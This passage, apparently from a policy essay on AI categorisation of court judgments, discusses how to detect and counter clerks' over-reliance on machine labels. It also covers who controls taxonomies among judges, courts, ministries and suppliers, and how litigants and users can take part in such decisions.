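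A clerk who has never chosen subject codes unaided can confirm a plausible label, but may not notice that a rarer one fits better. A court could measure any loss of skill by testing its clerks once a year on judgments without machine labels and comparing the scores over time. The filings that clerks route by hand to stay in practice would provide some of this data without extra work.

### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them?

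The EDPS suggests recording a person's own decision before they see the machine's answer, as some radiologists do. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, also showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made a first judgement, but it did not test this against showing the labels from the start. The crowdworker experiment supports the idea indirectly, because independent labels differed so much from assisted ones.

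This method also lets the court measure over-reliance. If a clerk first chooses the right label and then switches to the machine's wrong one, the record contains both labels. But the clerk has to read every judgment in full, so the court loses most of the time the software was meant to save. The method makes most sense for reference sets, difficult areas of law and a random sample of the rest.

Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues (2024), in *Automate or Assist?*, studied transcripts of US capital trials of women. Graduate assistants with legal backgrounds and a trained model had both labelled passages for gender stereotypes used against the defendant. Three lawyers with capital defence experience then judged 116 passages on which the assistants and the model disagreed, without knowing which labels came from the model.

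The lawyers sided with the model on 57% of the passages about the defendant's emotions, but on only 10% of those about sexualised descriptions. Always preferring the human label, or always the model's, would have produced many errors. The review also showed that the assistants had often missed descriptions of a lack of remorse, so the lawyers added a category for it. The study had no comparison group of lawyers who knew the source of each label, so it cannot show how much hiding the source helped.

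The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle". One person can check another's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer. Having two people read everything is expensive, but a court could send only the changed labels to a second reviewer.

In the earlier example, the second reviewer would read 49 judgments instead of 1,000. If the two reviewers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, and the machine's label stands unless both reject it, the second reviewer would confirm about 18 of the first reviewer's 30 good changes and almost none of the 19 bad ones. That would leave 32 errors instead of 39. If the software had made only 10 errors, about 7 would remain instead of 24. The actual benefit would be smaller, because real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult judgments.

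Reviewing a random sample twice helps estimate errors, but it does not correct labels outside the sample. The EDPS warns that a sample can miss errors that affect only a small group. The sample should therefore include extra judgments from small categories such as prisoners' rights.

Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and tells the screener immediately whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep people alert, but gives no figures for its effect. A court could seed 1,000 labels with 20 known errors. If a clerk found 12 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. The errors should be real ones from the past, because an invented one, such as a tax case labelled "divorce", is too easy to spot. The court must also correct the seeded errors before anyone can search the database.

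Seeing errors may make people more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had repeatedly seen fabricated citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. These ratings are self-reported, and careful students may simply find more fabrications.

Worledge and colleagues had their assistant cite quotations from the case file because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can increase over-reliance. They did not test the assistant without its citations, so their results don't show how much the citations contributed. In an experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. This is another reason to show the passage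 behind each label instead of a persuasive summary.

**Training.** Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant. Judges trained specifically on the assistant were more likely to adopt it. Such training is useful for a court whose staff ignore a good tool, but greater use is not evidence of better checking. A course on a categorisation system should include examples of its wrong labels and end with a test of how many new ones participants can find.

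## Who is in command when users, courts and suppliers disagree?

A clerk who has learned to spot wrong labels still cannot add a missing category, change how a search page ranks its results or end the supplier's contract. Those powers usually belong to other people, who may have good reasons to refuse the clerk's request. Whether anyone is in command of the whole system therefore depends on how a court divides these powers.

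### Who can decide what

Command could lie with the individual judge or lawyer, the court or judicial council (the body that governs a country's judges), the ministry or IT department, or the supplier or publisher. The table shows what each can usually decide about a system that a court buys.

| Decision | Judge or lawyer | Court or judicial council | Ministry or IT department | Supplier or publisher |
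|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to adopt the system | Can decline to use it, if there is another way to search | Approves or refuses it for judicial work | Pays for it and runs the purchase | Chooses what to sell, and on what terms |
| Which categories exist | Proposes changes | Approves the list and its definitions | Maintains the list, and may need fixed codes for statistics | Often supplies the first list, and charges for changes |
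| How results are ranked | Chooses among the orders on offer | Sets the criteria, if the contract allows | Adjusts the settings | Designs the formula, and may keep it secret |
| Whether to override one result | Yes, for their own work | Yes, for the shared record | Only to repair a technical fault | Only to repair a technical fault |

Lawyers in private practice have less say. The publisher of a commercial database usually sets both the categories and the ranking, and a law firm's main power is to cancel its subscription.

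In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Satterthwaite (2025) argues that judges should decide whether courts use AI and which tools they use. This should protect the independence of both individual judges and the judiciary as a whole, but these two kinds of independence can conflict. If a judicial council makes every judge use its own ranking, it prevents interference by the ministry but still constrains judges who distrust the ranking.

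Ministries often have more power than Satterthwaite would allow. Poland's justice minister developed the software that randomly assigns cases to judges and wrote the regulation governing it. The source code is unpublished, so neither judges nor parties can check how the software works, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*. One draw gave a single judge 56 cases and other judges few or none.

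A Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a judge chosen in this way still sits as an independent tribunal. The software had reassigned the cases in question after the first judge asked to be released. On 15 October 2026 the Court held that the new panel was an independent tribunal, even though the judge concerned could not challenge the reassignment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). The Court added that such a system should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference.

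The Polish software assigns cases at random, regardless of their content, so the ruling offers only indirect guidance on categorisation. It suggests that EU law does not stop a ministry from building software that distributes cases. A system that sorts cases by content would give the ministry more influence than a lottery does, because whoever defines "complex commercial case" also affects which judges hear such cases.

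CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines for courts are inconsistent about who should control technology and data. In paragraph 67, CEPEJ wants the judiciary to keep exclusive control of both. In paragraph 33 it also accepts control by "governmental entities", and in the executive summary it assigns control to the public authority that provides the judiciary's IT services, which may be the ministry.

A supplier's power comes mostly from the contract. Satterthwaite warns states not to accept terms that make them keep paying a licence fee or lose access to their own data and custom-built systems. CEPEJ recommends that courts be able to change provider without losing any functions, and return to the previous system if the new one brings no objective improvement. For a categorisation system, this means the court needs a right to export every label with its definition and history, so that a new supplier does not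 have to start from unlabelled judgments.

Even the supplier may not fully control the product. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* warns Indian courts about "wrappers", products built on another company's language model, because they make it harder to trace the data and training behind a result. If the other company replaces its model, the labels could change without the court or its supplier deciding to change them.

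### Default use and the right to opt out

For certainty and consistency, CEPEJ wants procedural law to determine the use of AI in advance, so that judges need not activate it (paragraph 43). But it also lets judges opt out of the AI's suggestions (paragraph 57).

The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different decisions. Suppose a procedural code provides that software will suggest precedents in every small claim. The legislature has decided where the software runs, so the parties know the rule in advance, but each judge can still choose not to receive the suggestions.

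But this solution gives up some of the consistency that paragraph 43 is meant to secure. If 6 of a court's 20 judges opt out, whether software helps with the research depends on which judge hears the case. A judge who can opt out one case at a time could also switch off the suggestions to avoid seeing inconvenient precedents. A court could reduce both problems by having judges opt out in advance, for a whole type of case, and telling the parties. That would also fit paragraph 46, where CEPEJ asks judges to develop criteria for using AI in different types of cases.

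Users cannot opt out of an automated categorisation when there is no separate suggestion to refuse. If software sends a claim to the employment division, for example, the judge there has already received it and cannot opt out. For routing, the equivalent of opting out would be a right to send the claim back for a person to classify. For a database, it would be the unfiltered access discussed earlier.

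Where the two recommendations still conflict, the opt-out should probably prevail. CEPEJ placed the opt-out under judicial independence and the right to a fair trial, while paragraph 43 is in a section on training. Paragraph 58 also states that the use of AI outputs "shall" never be mandatory, which is stronger than the "should" of paragraph 43. However, these are guidelines, so a judge may not be able to rely on them against a statute. A legislature that makes the software run by default should therefore put the opt-out in the same law.

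### The 2026 position statement in England and Wales

On 9 October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales divided command between a committee and the individual judge. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, applies to AI tools that judges use or that others use on their behalf.

A central steering group chaired by the lead AI judge assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can proceed, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The group is the "sole route for oversight" of developing, piloting and deploying AI tools, according to the statement quoted by Legal Cheek. Judges can raise concerns with the group. They may use only approved tools, and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.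 That judge "remains fully accountable", as quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026).

This arrangement puts a judge in charge of decisions on adoption, much as Satterthwaite recommends. It also leaves each judge free to reject a result. Birss described the same freedom to New Law Journal when discussing a tool that suggests details to anonymise: "The judge can use them or not".

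The rule that judges must review every output is harder to apply to categorisation. In the earlier example, a judge searching for courier cases gets a ranked list of 214 judgments, which would take nearly 18 hours to read at five minutes each. Satterthwaite calls this kind of difficulty "the myth of verification": repeating the software's work by hand cancels the time it saved, and a judge cannot easily tell whether flawed data shaped the result.

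The rule is workable if it covers only the labels and judgments that the judge relies on. But then nobody checks the judgments that the judge never sees because of the ranking, so the steering group would have to test for omissions before approving the tool. The judiciary's pilots examined how much human checking AI tools need, though for tasks such as summarising, transcription and document analysis.

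The division also separates responsibility from authority. A judge answers for results from a tool they did not choose and cannot alter. Their remedy is to raise the problem with the steering group, which helps only if the group has to respond. A deadline for replies and a published list of concerns would let other judges see whether it does.

The Ministry of Justice consulted the judiciary on its *AI action plan for justice* (2025), which provides for a Justice AI Unit and a separate steering group across departments. In December 2025, a justice minister told Parliament that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies (Levitt, *Courts*, 2025). Yet it was the ministry that announced trials in June 2026 of AI assistants to help criminal judges with tasks including legal research, according to an earlier article in Scottish Legal News.

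The judges' steering group can presumably refuse a tool the ministry has paid for, but it cannot make the ministry pay for the one judges would prefer. The ministry therefore keeps considerable power through its budget.

Morocco's judicial council also shares command with the government. It issued rules on 30 November 2026 for judges who use commercial AI, and it is working on a national system with the justice ministry and the Public Prosecutor's Office, according to iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules*. Prosecutors are a party in criminal cases, so defence lawyers would have reason to ask who chooses the categories.

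### A dispute over one category

Suppose a court's database adds 2,000 judgments a year under "employment status". About 300 of them concern couriers and drivers who find work through apps, and the employment judges want a separate category called "platform work". The court's managers object because their annual statistics have used the same categories for ten years, and moving 300 judgments would make disputes about employment status appear to fall by 15%. The supplier wants €40,000 to add the category and retrain the software.

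If the court only consults its judges, the managers listen, weigh the request against the cost and the statistics, and refuse. They can truthfully record that they consulted users. Nobody has to look for a compromise, because the managers can end the discussion whenever they like. The judges keep searching the full text for "courier" and "driver" and miss the judgments that use other words.

Suppose that judges and managers sit on a panel and must agree on the answer. The managers need a stable total, and the judges need to find the cases. Making "platform work" a subcategory of "employment status" meets both needs, because the judges can find the cases in the subcategory and the total stays at 2,000.

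The panel also has a reason to question the supplier's price of €40,000. Clerks could check the 2,000 judgments by hand for the new subcategory. At three minutes each, this would take 100 hours a year, or €4,000 at €40 an hour. The supplier's price would take ten years to recover, even if the software made no mistakes. The panel could start with manual labels and reconsider after a year. By then it would know how many people use the category, and it would have a reference set if it still wanted to automate the work.

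Reasonable managers might find the same compromise after a consultation, so sharing the decision matters most when managers don't want to look for one. But sharing it takes more meetings and can end in deadlock, so the panel needs a rule for breaking deadlocks, such as a one-year trial of any change that leaves the published totals intact. The panel also needs a fixed budget, because users who never have to choose between two improvements will ask for both.

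The supplier has no vote on changes to the categories, but the price it charges can determine whether a change is made. A court can agree prices for new categories in the original contract, while suppliers are still competing for it, or keep the right to add categories itself. CEPEJ wants contracts to provide for continuous stakeholder involvement, for example through oversight committees. Such a committee will achieve little if the court has to negotiate a new price for every change the committee requests.

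### Does participation only legitimise decisions already made?

Arnstein (1969) argued that participation without a redistribution of power allows those in charge to claim that they considered all sides, although only some sides benefit. Her ladder of participation has eight rungs, with consultation on the fourth. On the fifth, "placation", people may sit on a committee and advise, but others judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. Arnstein counted both as tokenism. Coventry City Council's summary, *arnstein ladder of participation*, puts the start of real power at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens and power-holders negotiate. A users' committee that can only recommend withdrawing a system would be on the fifth rung.

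Few AI projects share that much power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 projects that involved stakeholders. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) reports that only three of these involved stakeholders throughout the design process, and only ten involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose. The review covered AI projects in general, but its figures suggest that Palmirani's "every step" would be an unusually demanding standard.

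People can also contribute a lot of work without gaining any influence. *ONION* (2025) distinguishes participation as work from participation as consultation and as justice. Law students who label thousands of sentences for a reference set may have no say in which labels exist. If 30 judges have attended workshops on a taxonomy, managers can later tell critics that judges helped to design it, even if the managers rejected every objection the judges raised. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, also describes the risk that participation will leave existing authority unchanged or even legitimise it.

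The main reply is that a shared taxonomy cannot follow every user's preferences. Lawyers for couriers might want a category called "bogus self-employment", while lawyers for the companies might prefer "independent contractors". Each name favours one side, and using both would split similar judgments between two categories. Somebody must also be accountable for the result. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for giving communities power over AI, but accepts that legal accountability and technical oversight may limit participation in areas such as criminal justice.

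This reply justifies refusing particular requests, but not letting managers decide every request alone. A panel could reject both names, choose "platform work" and publish its reasons. Users could also keep private tags alongside the shared categories, so that a courier's lawyer could collect cases of "bogus self-employment" without changing what anyone else finds.

### Litigants

Litigants rarely have a seat on such panels, although a wrong category can harm them directly. For example, a tenant who withholds rent because of damp may find that software has filed the dispute under "rent arrears" and sent it to a list for simple debts. Satterthwaite notes that miscategorising a case can cause delay, and that people may have no meaningful way to appeal against such administrative steps. Consulting lawyers does not fill the gap, because the people who work in the justice system are often not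 the people who have legal problems.

Litigants who go to court only once are also hard to consult, and they may never learn that software sorted their case. Banks, insurers and large landlords go to court often and are much easier to find. Satterthwaite warns that such repeat players may gain from AI in court administration, and that sophisticated users could manipulate the software that sorts incoming cases. An open consultation might therefore attract mostly the parties who least need its protection.

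*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) extends the idea of meaningful participation to people who are only indirectly connected to an AI system, as most litigants are. In practice, they tend to enter the discussion late. In January 2025 the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body in England and Wales, began to study the use of AI to prepare court documents, but its terms of reference left out litigants without a lawyer. Consultees raised so many concerns about these litigants that the final report, in October 2026, called for urgent guidance for them, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026).

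A court could give seats on its panel to advice centres and tenants' associations, which see many such cases. It could also use the letter acknowledging a claim to state the category in plain words and explain how to object. CEPEJ suggests collecting feedback from citizens when courts evaluate a system, but that comes too late to help a tenant whose case is already on the wrong list.

The Polish case raises the possibility of a stronger right. According to EU Law Radar, Advocate General Spielmann advised the Court of Justice in March 2026 that EU law need not give judges a remedy against the allocation of cases, as long as the parties or the court itself can have its lawfulness reviewed within the dispute. Under that proposal, a litigant could challenge an allocation that the judge could not, but would first need to know how the software had sorted the case.
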